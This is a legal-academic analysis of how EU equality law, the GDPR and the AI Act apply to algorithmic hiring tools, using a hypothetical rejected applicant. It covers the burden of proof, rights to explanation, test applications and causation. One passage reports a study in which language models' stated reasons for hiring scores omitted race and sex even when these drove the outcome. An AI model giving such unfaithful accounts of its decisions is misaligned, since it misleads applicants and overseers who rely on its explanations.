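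### Whether correcting the disparity is itself discrimination

Poe argues that many of the usual ways for a company to remove a disparity from its own hiring tool are unlawful. Developers can edit the training data, change the algorithm's goal or adjust the finished scores until men and women do equally well, and Poe cites an investigation that found several commercial hiring tools doing something of this kind. If the groups really differ in average qualifications, he says, equal results require marking some people up and others down because of their group.

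Poe relies on three cases about public sector jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen automatically preferred the woman when two candidates were equally qualified and women were underrepresented. The Court held that EU law did not allow this. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the rule made an exception whenever something about the male candidate tipped the balance in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), a Swedish university had appointed a woman ahead of a better-qualified man. The Court held that such a preference was unlawful even if the difference in qualifications was small. Poe argues that software that adjusts scores by group is worse than the rule in *Marschall* because it never assesses the candidates objectively and allows no exception.

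Ana's company could make the correction in two ways. It could invite six more women and six fewer men, so that about 9.6% of each group got an interview. Six men would then lose their places to women with lower scores only because of their sex, and Poe's objection seems strong. Alternatively, the company could drop the gap penalty for everyone. A man with a gap would gain exactly as much as Ana, and nobody's score would depend on sex. Poe accepts pruning neutral criteria as a form of positive action, yet he objects to curating the training data. His argument needs a clearer line between changing a criterion for everyone and adding points for one group.

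In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) dispute Poe's starting point. They argue that calling a correction "positive action" assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral. If it was not, the correction often just prevents discrimination, and the strict case law on preferences does not apply. Poe treats accuracy as a measure of how objectively a tool assesses qualifications, but a tool that perfectly reproduced the old marks at Ana's company would undervalue every woman by 13 points.

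An older disagreement lies behind this one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argued in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that some fairness measures, such as equal error rates across groups, take the existing data as the standard and so preserve the inequality in them. They think EU law aims at more than this. Poe accuses them of confusing equal opportunity with equal results. A difference in the data may reflect prejudice, a real difference in skills acquired under unequal conditions, or both, so much depends on the facts of the case.

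Poe also describes a ruling that weakens his case where software only picks people for interview. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented, because an interview does not decide who gets the job. A correction at the shortlisting stage looks more like the rule in *Badeck* than the one in *Kalanke*. But the women in *Badeck* had to meet all the conditions for the post, and the rule came from the state. EU law allows Member States to keep or adopt such measures, but a private company that acts without any basis in national law takes a risk.

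The AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to correct bias. This implies that some corrections are lawful, but the Act does not specify which ones. For now, a company is safest if it changes the criteria for everyone and can show that the new criteria suit the job at least as well as the old ones.

### Older women and the ruling in *Parris*

A tool can also single out people who share two listed characteristics. Suppose another company receives 100 applications each from younger women, older women, younger men and older men. It invites 15 of the younger women and 15 of the older men, but only 5 of the older women and 5 of the younger men. Women and men then have the same overall invitation rate, 10%, as do younger and older applicants, so comparing one characteristic at a time shows no disadvantage.

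A claim by the older women is difficult because of *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that paid a pension to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64 and had been with his partner for some 30 years. No gay member born before 1951 could meet the condition. The Court of Justice found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, and none on grounds of age, because Directive 2000/78 lets pension schemes set age limits. It then held that a rule that does not discriminate on either ground alone cannot discriminate on the two combined.

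Xenidis expects discrimination on a combination of grounds to become more common with machine learning, because profiling divides people into ever finer groups. She also warns that checks for bias can miss the smallest groups unless someone looks for them. She cites a test of commercial face recognition software that misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women in 21% to 35% of cases. In a 2015 European survey, about a quarter of the discrimination people reported involved more than one ground.

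A claimant may be able to avoid *Parris* by narrowing the comparison. Among the older applicants, the company invited 5% of the women and 15% of the men, which is a difference by sex alone. The Court has accepted claims about part of a protected group, for example in *Roca Álvarez* (2010), which concerned a subgroup of fathers. The conditional measure of Wachter and colleagues helps the applicant here, whereas it helped the company in Ana's case. Narrowing the comparison would not have helped Mr Parris, since the Court had already excused both the age limit and the lack of civil partnerships.

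The 2023 directive on pay transparency has since defined discrimination to include discrimination based on a combination of sex and another listed ground, but it deals with pay and does not cover shortlisting. It also does not help where the tool combines a listed ground with an unlisted one, or several unlisted ones.

### People whom only the software groups together

The applicants who share Ana's browser and typing data are in an even weaker position. Indirect discrimination requires a group defined by a listed characteristic, and nobody has identified such a group among them. They also do not know each other or know that they form a group.

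Sandra Wachter (2022) argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that the law should protect such groups. Many protected characteristics are impossible or very hard to change. She says that membership of a group made by an algorithm works the same way in practice, because members cannot see the criterion, may not understand it if told, and cannot rely on it staying the same. Ana could take a course to fill a gap in her CV, but she has no idea how to change her typing to suit the tool.

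The theory describes a real harm, and it explains why typing patterns might matter even though no one despises people for them. It fits the existing law less well. Religion is protected although people can change it, while in *Chacón Navas* the Court refused to add sickness, which nobody chooses, to the protected grounds. The theory may also cover too much, since applicants have never been able to control whether a recruiter reads their letter before or after lunch, or dislikes their surname for no reason he could explain. It needs a further criterion to single out software. The most plausible one is scale, because an arbitrary preference built into a widely sold tool can exclude an applicant from every job in her field, rather than only the one a particular recruiter is filling.

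Xenidis looks to the open list in Article 21 of the Charter to address new patterns of disadvantage, but the difficulties with that list would all apply here. A claimant might prefer the general principle in its broad form, which does not require the claimant to identify a group and would make the company give an objective reason for a score it cannot interpret.

But the same requirement would apply to many other hiring rules. An employer might discard CVs with a spelling mistake, favour people who write by hand or stop reading after the first 50 applications. Each of these rules can exclude applicants who are no worse than those invited to interview. If the general principle applied in full to private hiring, every rejected applicant could demand an objective reason, and judges would have to decide which reasons were good enough.

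That would conflict with Article 16 of the Charter, since the freedom to conduct a business includes the freedom to choose whom to contract with. In *J.K. v TP* (2023), the Court did hold that a Polish broadcaster could not rely on this freedom to refuse a contract to a self-employed video editor because of his sexual orientation. But by listing sexual orientation in Directive 2000/78, the legislature had already decided that protection from such discrimination outweighed the employer's choice. No legislature has made that decision for typing patterns, so a court that applied the general principle would be making it alone.

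German constitutional law offers a narrower version. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a football club's nationwide stadium ban on a fan. It said that private parties do not generally owe each other equal treatment, but that someone who opens events to a large public may not exclude people without an objective reason if the exclusion largely decides whether they can take part in social life. The fan still lost, because the club had grounds to expect trouble.

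By analogy, a court could require an objective reason when one vendor's tool screens applicants for most employers in a sector. An unexplained typing score would not meet this requirement, but a company could still prefer applicants with a short commute. The analogy is imperfect because football clubs sell tickets to almost anyone, while employers choose individuals. The Court of Justice has not adopted this approach for the EU principle. Even if it did, an applicant rejected by a single company, as Ana was, would probably not be protected, because she could still apply to other employers.

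## The burden of proof and access to evidence

When Ana is rejected, she knows her own CV, the job advertisement and that she was not invited to an interview. The company or its vendor holds the score, the weights and the other 999 applications. The equality directives address this imbalance by dividing the burden of proof between the two sides, and the GDPR and other EU laws give her some rights to information. These rules help her a good deal in challenging the tool's use of the career gap, but very little with its use of the typing pattern.

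### The two-stage rule

All three equality directives contain nearly the same rule. The claimant must first establish a prima facie case by proving facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment, and the employer loses if the court remains undecided. The rule does not apply in criminal proceedings, and Member States may adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

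Ana still has to prove the underlying facts in the ordinary way, such as that she has a gap and that it cost her points. The rule spares her only the last step, from those facts to the conclusion that the company discriminated. National judges decide when the facts are enough. Parviainen reports two attempts by scholars to describe the threshold. Farkas and O'Farrell require facts that call for an explanation, and discrimination must be a plausible one. Vale and colleagues require only that a court could find discrimination if the employer gave no adequate explanation, even if another court might not.

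Under either version, being qualified, female and unsuccessful cannot be enough. In Ana's round, 368 women and 536 men were rejected, so some further fact has to distinguish her from people who lost out in ordinary competition.

In a claim of indirect discrimination, the claimant must prove the disadvantage and the employer must prove the justification. Beale, in a paper for the Academy of European Law, gives the example of a train company that requires all drivers to work flexible shifts around the clock. A driver who says that this disadvantages women would ordinarily need some evidence of how many of the company's staff can comply, and the company has those figures. Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, expects direct discrimination claims involving machine learning to fail because the claimant cannot see enough to make a prima facie case. In indirect discrimination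 claims, Carter expects most of the trouble to come after the burden has shifted, when the employer gives objective factors as its reason.

### Secret criteria, statistics and public statements

The Court of Justice began to shift the burden of proof before any directive required it. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements. Only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements, according to the headnote in ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991). A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.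 Otherwise women would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

A secret scoring formula resembles the undisclosed criteria for pay supplements in *Danfoss*, but that judgment also requires the claimant to show a disparity. The difference between men's and women's invitation rates in Ana's round could easily be due to chance. She would do better to compare how many women and men lose points for a career gap, if she could get those figures.

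*Royal Copenhagen* (1995), officially *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, is a more cautious ruling on piecework at a porcelain factory. In a piecework scheme, a difference in average earnings does not by itself establish discrimination, because one group may produce more. However, the employer may have to prove there was no discrimination if nobody can identify the factors that determined the rates. According to the summary of the case, significant statistics are enough when they show an appreciable difference in pay between two jobs of equal value, one done almost exclusively by women and the other mainly by men.

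The Court had taken that second point from *Enderby* (1993). Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist in the British health service, earned £10,106 a year, while a clinical psychologist of similar seniority earned £12,527 and a pharmacist £14,106. Almost all speech therapists were women. The Court held that the employer had to justify the difference if the statistics met the conditions it later repeated in *Seymour-Smith*.

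*Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019) is probably the most useful ruling for Ana. A researcher at the Medical University of Vienna complained that Austrian law allowed universities to keep part-time staff on fixed-term contracts for longer than full-time staff, and that most part-time staff were women. The Court held that a claimant who cannot get specific figures about the workers affected, or can get them only with difficulty, may rely on general labour market statistics. Ana could therefore use national figures on how many women and men interrupt their careers, without first obtaining the company's list of applicants.

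An employer's own words can also shift the burden. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court found this enough to presume direct discrimination, even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its hiring did not match the statement. Few employers say such things publicly, but those who use a language model have to write instructions for it, and an instruction to prefer "young and energetic" candidates would be strong evidence if it came to light.

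### When the employer refuses to answer

The Court has twice declined to give rejected applicants a right to information under equality law. In *Kelly* (2011), University College Dublin had refused a qualified teacher a place on its master's course in social work. He believed he was better qualified than some of the women admitted, and asked for their application forms and scoring sheets. The Court held that the directive on the burden of proof did not entitle him to them. But it said that refusing to disclose them could undermine the directive's purpose, and left the Irish court to check whether it did so in his case.

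Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, applied twice for the same software job at Speech Design in Germany. The company rejected her both times without an interview and gave no reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), summarises the ruling. Ms Meister had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, or by what criteria. But a court could treat a refusal to give any information as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise, yet had not invited her to an interview after either advertisement.

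Even so, the German Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013 because the company's silence and the other facts together did not support a presumption of discrimination. A refusal to answer helps a claimant who already has some evidence, but it can hardly replace that evidence, because an employer may stay silent for fear of being sued by everyone it turns down.

Some national laws go further. Sweden's Discrimination Act lets a rejected applicant ask for written details of the education, experience and other qualifications of the person who got the interview or the job. These details would show the applicant whether the successful candidate had stronger qualifications, but not why the software preferred that candidate.

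### Who must prove what on an unlisted ground

The directives shift the burden of proof only for discrimination on the grounds they list. If Ana relied on Article 21 of the Charter or the general principle to challenge the typing pattern, this shift would not apply. No court has ruled on what would apply instead.

Under the conventional approach, national procedural law governs EU claims where EU law has no rule of its own, subject to two limits. Under the principle of equivalence, a state may not treat an EU claim less favourably than a similar domestic one. Under the principle of effectiveness, its rules may not make an EU right practically impossible or excessively difficult to enforce.

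The principle of equivalence can help claimants. The French Labour Code lightens the burden of proof for every ground it lists, including place of residence, which comes from French law alone. An applicant in France with an EU claim on a comparable ground could ask for the same lighter burden. The employer would reply that the closest domestic claim is an ordinary action for damages, where the claimant bears the full burden of proof. In a country that recognises only the EU's grounds, there may be no other claim to compare it with.

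The principle of effectiveness mostly helps claimants obtain documents. In *Laboratoires Boiron* (2006), a drug company could win a tax refund only by proving facts about its competitors' costs. The Court held that if this proof was impossible or excessively difficult to obtain, the French judges had to use every procedure available to them, including orders to produce documents. By analogy, a judge could order Ana's company to hand over its scoring records. The company would not have to prove that it did not discriminate, and Ana would still lose if the records contained no evidence of discrimination.

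A more ambitious answer extends *Danfoss*. If the Court could shift the burden in 1989 without a directive requiring it, because workers otherwise had no effective means of enforcing a Treaty right, it could do so again for a Charter right. One objection is that the legislature has since written the rule down for the listed grounds only, and the Court refused in *Chacón Navas* to extend a directive by analogy. Another is that *Danfoss* compared the average pay of two known groups. The only group behind the typing pattern is the people the software scored lower, so showing that they scored lower on average adds nothing.

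Ana might do better with the broad form of the general principle. In *Arcelor*, once the Court had found that the steel and aluminium industries were comparable and treated differently, the EU legislature had to demonstrate objective criteria for the difference. The claimant did not have to prove hostility towards steel producers. If the same rule applied to employers, Ana would need to prove only that the company preferred a comparable applicant, and the company would have to explain the typing score. But this assumes that the principle binds private employers on unlisted grounds, which is the most doubtful part of her case.

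The last candidate is Article 47 of the Charter, the right to an effective remedy, which already has horizontal effect. It also requires a fair hearing, in which neither side is at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. A judge could use it to order disclosure, or perhaps to draw conclusions from a refusal. But Article 47 protects people whose rights under EU law have been violated, so it too depends on the claimant having such a right.

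### Whether *K.L. v X* gives a right to reasons

In *K.L. v X*, the Court was concerned that a fixed-term worker dismissed without being given reasons had to sue to find out whether he had a claim worth bringing. A rejected applicant is in a similar and arguably worse position, because a dismissed worker at least knows his colleagues and how the company treated them.

The ruling is nevertheless a poor basis for a general right to reasons. Polish law already required employers to give permanent staff reasons for dismissal, so the Court could tell national judges to disapply the exception for other staff. Most Member States do not oblige private employers to give reasons to any rejected applicant, so judges there would have no exception to disapply. The Charter also protects workers against unjustified dismissal, but there is no right to be hired. *Meister*, which concerned hiring, also still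 stands.

*K.L. v X* is more useful to someone who already has a right to information. If a national law let employers withhold an explanation that EU law requires, an applicant could cite the judgment to argue that the national law obstructs access to a court. Pisapia (2025), in *The Non-Discrimination Principle as a General Principle of the EU Law*, similarly argues that the non-discrimination principle and Article 47 should together guide the interpretation of the EU's digital legislation. Courts can already use them this way, though the role is modest.

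The GDPR has its own rule on the burden of proof, which applies to the typing pattern. Article 5(2) requires the company to demonstrate that it processes data fairly and uses only relevant and necessary data. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which arose from the hacking of the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that in a claim for damages the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. Ana could therefore claim that the company breached the GDPR by scoring data it cannot interpret. The company would have to show why it needed the data, and she would not have to name a protected group. Winning this claim, however, would not necessarily establish that anyone discriminated against her.

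### Access to data and explanations under the GDPR

Anyone who applies for a job can ask the company for a copy of their personal data, whether or not a human made the decision. The Court reads "personal data" widely enough to include an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper (*Nowak*, 2017), so a tool's score for an applicant should also count. The request is normally free, and the company must answer within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. In *FT* (2023), the Court held that a patient who wanted his medical records in order to sue his dentist did not have to give a reason for his request. An applicant can therefore use the right to prepare a lawsuit.

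Ana's right to an explanation of the score depends on who really made the decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" if software alone took a decision with serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court rejected a German credit agency's argument that it only calculated scores and that the banks took the decisions. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

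This should cover Ana's rejection. The recruiter opened only the applications above the cut-off, so her score of 66 determined the outcome. If a recruiter had read every application and sometimes departed from the ranking, Ana could still ask for her data and score, but probably not for an explanation. A company can therefore avoid the duty to explain by adding a real human check. Having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading the application would not be enough, but an applicant will find it hard to prove that this happened.

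In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and what result it produced. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language, so that she can see which of her data the agency used and how. Supplying a complex formula does not satisfy this duty, and the agency must still explain the decision even if its system is complex.

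The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This would be nearly ideal for Ana, because the company would have to tell her something like "without the career gap you would have scored 71, and the cut-off was 70". She would then know which criterion to challenge and could show that it kept her from getting an interview.

Companies that rely on language models will find the duty harder to meet. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, the reasons that the models wrote never mentioned race or sex, even when these had changed the outcome. A company that passed on such reasons would not be describing the principles "actually applied". To describe them, it would have to change parts of the application and score it again, as a tester would.

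The agency had also pleaded trade secrets, and an Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that relies on secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's data. Ana has no right under the GDPR to the other applicants' scores, but a judge could order the company to disclose a list with the names removed, if national procedure allows it and the list is necessary for her case.

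The procedure can be slow. The customer won in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce the decision more than five years later. In Germany, by contrast, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation in writing. The Court accepted this limit in *Bulicke* (2010), provided the period starts only when the applicant learns of the discrimination. Even so, an applicant would be wise to send her claim without waiting for the company's explanation.

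### If the company breaks its duty to explain

Unlike Speech Design, which had no duty to answer Ms Meister, Ana's company must answer Ana. Parviainen argues that a breach of this duty could be enough by itself to shift the burden, especially if the employer ignored the request completely. She points to the AI Liability Directive, a Commission proposal from 2022, as a sign that the legislature was ready to go further than *Meister*. Under the proposal, a court could presume that a company had breached its duty of care if it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence.

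The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect the Council and the Parliament to agree, and it formally did so that October. The closest rule in force is in the 2023 directive on pay transparency. In disputes about pay, an employer that has not met its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was plainly unintentional and minor. The EU legislature can therefore attach this consequence to an information duty, but it has not done so for hiring.

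A court could still rely on *Meister* to treat a company's refusal to disclose information as some evidence of discrimination. An unlawful refusal is more suspicious than a lawful one, so it should carry more weight. But a company may ignore a request because it is disorganised, and its silence about an applicant's score does not show whether sex affected that score. It seems reasonable to require at least one fact that connects the score with a listed ground, such as a career gap on the applicant's CV, combined with national statistics on who has such gaps.

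### Article 86 of the AI Act and the changes of 2026

Article 86 of the AI Act would help applicants whom an employer rejects on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a recruiter made the final decision. They could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so applicants rejected by software alone would normally rely on the GDPR.

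The 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows, but they postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant can argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026 and refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which already names recruitment software. An employer can reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The employer's reading seems more likely to prevail. The exemption for systems already on the market is also worded to cover the whole regulation, so many applicants could not rely on Article 86 even after December 2027 unless the tool's design had changed significantly.

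It is also unclear what "main elements" means. According to Parviainen, Carter suggests that the phrase could include data showing how bias arose from the training records or the choice of features. Such data would give an applicant the information needed to claim direct discrimination, but a court might well accept a list of the criteria that counted most.

In a separate proposal in November 2025, the Commission suggested rewriting the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, says the change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Employers could treat automated decisions as necessary for a contract even if a human could make them. This would make automated rejections easier to defend, but it would not obviously remove the right to an explanation.

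The proposed change to access requests is more dangerous for someone in Ana's position. It would let a company refuse or charge for a request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer would surely argue that preparing a discrimination claim is such a purpose, which would undo much of *FT*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported on 16 July that the proposal was still before the Council and the Parliament. Until they adopt it, the present rules apply.

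### Equality bodies and other authorities

An applicant can get help from a national equality body. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for these bodies, and Member States had until June 2026 to implement them. Equality bodies must be able to help victims and take part in court cases. They must also be able to inquire into suspected discrimination, with effective access to the information and documents they need, although a state may give the power of inquiry to another authority.

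This could overcome one of the main problems with proving indirect discrimination, because an equality body can look at all 1,000 applications, while Ana can see only her own. It can also notice when several people complain about the same tool. But the directives cover only the listed grounds, so an equality body need not pursue a case about the typing pattern unless national law extends its role beyond them.

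Data protection authorities have no such limit. They can demand all the personal data and information they need from a company, including data on the typing pattern, and anyone can complain to them for free. However, they decide whether the company broke the GDPR, not whether it discriminated.

Applicants for platform work, such as delivery riders, can also get information under the Platform Work Directive, which Member States had to implement by 2 December 2026. It requires platforms to tell applicants about the automated systems they use in the selection procedure. Palmirotta (2024), in *United we stand, divided we fall*, recommends combining the directive with the GDPR and the AI Act to make up for weaknesses in discrimination law. The directive does not help Ana because her company is not a platform.

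### Test applications

Applicants can also create evidence by sending the tool two applications that differ in one respect. EU law neither requires nor forbids national courts to accept such tests. The equality directives leave the means of proving discrimination to national law and mention statistics as one possibility. French criminal law has expressly accepted testing since 2006.

*Kratzer* (2016) limits what a tester can claim. Kratzer applied for a trainee post at an insurance company. When it rejected him, he demanded €14,000 for age discrimination. The company then invited him to an interview, but he refused to come until it had paid. The Court held that a person who applies for a job only to claim compensation is not seeking access to employment and cannot rely on the equality directives. Such a claim may also be an abuse of rights. But the Court did not rule out tests as evidence.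 Ana wanted the job, so the judgment does not stop her from relying on a second application that she or an organisation sent to check the first.

If Ana sent the same CV under a man's name, the tool would score it at 66 again, since it does not use sex as an input, and the company could cite the result in its defence. She should instead remove the gap from the CV. The score would then rise to 71, or she would receive an invitation, which would prove that the gap affected the outcome. She would still need statistics to connect the gap with sex.

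Parviainen doubts that tests work on tools built on language models, because the same application can produce different answers. Her concern is justified for a single pair. If the gap lowers the score by 5 points on average, and the score for one application varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, removing the gap would appear to make no difference, or to lower the score, in about one pair out of five. Averaging 20 pairs reduces this chance variation and would almost always reveal the penalty. If the tester saw only invitations and rejections, Ana's application would pass the cut-off in about 16% of runs with the gap and 60% without it, so 20 applications of each kind would usually be enough to show a difference.

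The practical problems are more serious. An outsider can rarely submit 40 applications for one vacancy without the employer noticing, and the vacancy may close or the vendor may update the model before the test is finished. Test applications also contain invented facts, which some courts may dislike. A court-appointed expert could avoid these problems by running the same test on the company's own system with its original settings. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency needed to disclose.

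### What Ana could obtain, and whether it shifts the burden

| Evidence | Where Ana could get it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Her data and score | The company, on request under the GDPR | She scored 66 |
| Explanation of the score | The company, because nobody read her application | Without the gap she would have scored 71 and passed the cut-off |
| General figures on career breaks | Public statistics | Women interrupt their careers more often than men |
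| Results for all 1,000 applicants, without names | A court order or an equality body's inquiry | The penalty affects half of the women and a sixth of the men |
| The old recruiters' marks | A court order or an inquiry, if anyone kept them | Whether prejudice against women produced the penalty |
| Meaning of the browser and typing data | Nobody | Nothing, because the company does not know either |

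For indirect sex discrimination, the first three items should be enough. Together they identify a neutral criterion, show that it harmed Ana, and indicate that it generally puts women at a disadvantage. Under *Schuch-Ghannadan*, a court should not insist on the company's own figures if she cannot easily get them. The company could still produce them, but in this case they would support her. The company would then have to justify the penalty with better evidence than the marks from which the tool learned.

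A claim of direct discrimination is harder, because the explanation of her score would not show whether the penalty came from prejudice against women. The burden of proof probably stays with her unless a court orders disclosure of the old marks and the earlier applicants' sex.

Her claim about the postcode depends on whether it lowered her score and on who lives there. If public figures show that the marked-down areas have a high share of residents from particular ethnic minorities, she can use the same method as for the gap. But some Member States collect no statistics on ethnic origin, and the company probably has none on its applicants. She might have to rely on data about nationality or country of birth, which the Court accepts only alongside other evidence.

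The typing pattern gives no basis for presuming discrimination on a listed ground, so no evidence the applicant obtains about it would shift the burden of proof under the directives. She can make the company defend its use of the data under the GDPR, where its inability to explain the data would count against it. Under the general principle, she would first have to persuade a court that the company owed her equal treatment regardless of typing pattern.

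## Causation, responsibility and remedy

Even with a presumption of discrimination in her favour, Ana has to show how the discrimination affected her. When software makes the selection, this question of causation has three parts: whether sex shaped the tool's rule, whether that rule lowered her score, and whether the lower score changed what happened to her application.

### What each kind of claim requires

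Direct discrimination requires that the employer treated the applicant worse because of a protected ground such as sex, which Parviainen calls a causation requirement. The claimant can avoid this requirement only if the employer's criterion is inextricably linked to the ground. Otherwise, the ground must have determined the decision, as in *CHEZ*.

A claimant alleging indirect discrimination does not have to explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage. They must show that it does, and that it disadvantaged them too. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop* (2017), under a statute that implemented the EU directives. Older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The employer could still argue that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

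Whether the lower score changed the outcome matters mostly for what a claimant can recover and less for liability. In *Feryn* the Court of Justice found discrimination although nobody had identified an applicant who lost anything.

| Question | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination | Ana's gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did sex shape the rule? | Essential, unless the criterion has an inextricable link with sex | Irrelevant, but the rule must disadvantage women | Yes, if the old marks were biased against women |
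| Did the rule lower her score? | Essential | Essential | Yes, by 5 points |
| Did the lower score change the outcome? | Mainly affects the remedy | Mainly affects the remedy | Yes, if 70 was a fixed minimum |

### Three ways of changing Ana's application

The directives compare a person's treatment with how someone else "is, has been or would be treated". A judge may therefore ask what would have happened in a hypothetical case, and the answer depends on which facts the judge changes.

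Changing only Ana's sex leaves her score at 66, and the same application submitted under a man's name would also score 66. This shows that the tool does not react to sex, which is useful to know about a tool that reads names or whole CVs. But sex may still have played a part in making the rule. The electricity company in *CHEZ* would have passed the same test, because a non-Roma family would have had its meter on the same kind of pylon.

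If the career gap is removed instead, her score is 71 and she is invited. A court can use this test fairly easily because it needs only her application and the tool. The test proves that the penalty lowered her score by 5 points.

Recalculating Ana's score alone shows a little less about whether she would have been invited, because everyone else's score stays the same. If the company dropped the penalty for all 300 applicants with a gap, 12% of them would reach 70 instead of 4%, and the total number passing would rise from 96 to 120. Ana, with 71, would pass if the minimum stayed at 70, but if there were only 96 places, the cut-off would have to rise and she might fall just short.

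The hardest version of the question is what Ana's career would have been had she been a man. In her round, three of every six women have a gap, compared with one of every six men. If the men and women were otherwise alike, and being a woman never prevented a gap, then two of those three women's gaps came from being a woman. There is therefore about a two in three chance that Ana would have had no gap as a man. In that case, she would also have gained experience while she was actually out of work. If her gap lasted three years, her score would have been 77, not 71.

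A court cannot sensibly reconstruct one claimant's life in this way, and indirect discrimination law does not require it to. Comparing how many women and men have a gap shows the effect on the group, and testing Ana's application without the gap links her to that effect.

Changing the application is the wrong test for direct discrimination, because any prejudice is in the marks used to train the tool. An expert would have to add back the 13 points that the old recruiters took off women's marks, retrain the tool and see whether the gap penalty disappeared. It would disappear at Ana's company, but in a real case the expert would first have to estimate how many points the recruiters had taken off.

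### When the score changes from run to run

Repeated runs can measure the average effect of a gap even if the tool is built on a language model and scores the same CV differently each time. But Ana's rejection came from one run, and no later test can repeat that run exactly unless the company recorded its settings.

In the earlier example, where scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, Ana passes in 16 runs out of 100 with the gap and in 60 without it. If chance had affected both versions alike, 44 of the 84 runs she fails with the gap, or 52%, would have ended in an invitation without it. A judge who asks whether the gap probably cost her the invitation would therefore find only slightly better than even odds that it did, although the gap plainly did her a lot of harm.

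It makes more sense to say that the penalty cut her chance of an interview from 60% to 16%, and to treat that reduction as the loss. National law determines whether a court can do this. French courts compensate lost chances, while German law has been more reluctant. Either way, the company should not benefit from the uncertainty, since it could have used a tool that gives consistent scores.

### Whether causation is a problem of information

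Carter argues that causation in these cases is fundamentally an "informational challenge". Machine learning is statistically complex and opaque, so applicants cannot obtain the proof that the equality directives require, even when discrimination has occurred. She proposes three ways to address this: interpreting the law in light of the Charter, using data protection rights, and relying on the AI legislation then forthcoming.

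*Dun & Bradstreet* has strengthened the data protection route since she wrote, but the legislative route has weakened because the Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive and the EU postponed the main rules for hiring tools.

Her argument fits Ana's career gap well. The facts exist, and an expert given the tool, the old marks and a list of the earlier applicants' sex could answer all three causal questions. Her argument fits the typing pattern badly, because disclosure cannot reveal a connection with a listed ground that nobody has found. Information also cannot settle which change a judge should imagine. The company and Ana could agree on every figure in her case and still disagree on whether to alter her sex, her gap or the old marks. The Court of Justice has not yet made that legal choice for software.

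### Employer, vendor and recruiter

Ana's employer is the obvious defendant. It cannot defend itself by saying it did not understand the software, because the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that liability for discrimination does not depend on fault. Germany later argued that its own fault requirement did no harm because fault was easy to prove. The Court rejected that argument in *Nils Draehmpaehl v Urania Immobilienservice OHG* (1997).

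The recruiter saw only the shortlist and never formed an opinion of Ana. This does not help the company, because it chose the cut-off. With a cut-off of 65 she would have had an interview, so the company's decision turned a loss of 5 points into a rejection. Adding a person at the end of the process cannot correct an earlier step that person took no part in.

The vendor's position is less clear. The equality directives apply to "all persons" in the public and private sectors, which could include a company that ranks applicants for others. But national statutes are often written only for employers. The German equal treatment act, quoted in the Court of Justice's *Susanne Bulicke contre Deutsche Büro Service GmbH* (2010), makes the employer pay compensation. The Court of Justice has not ruled on a software vendor's responsibility. The Dutch opinion against Meta over its job advertisements suggests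 that an equality body may hold a company responsible for the effects of its own algorithm even when other firms do the hiring.

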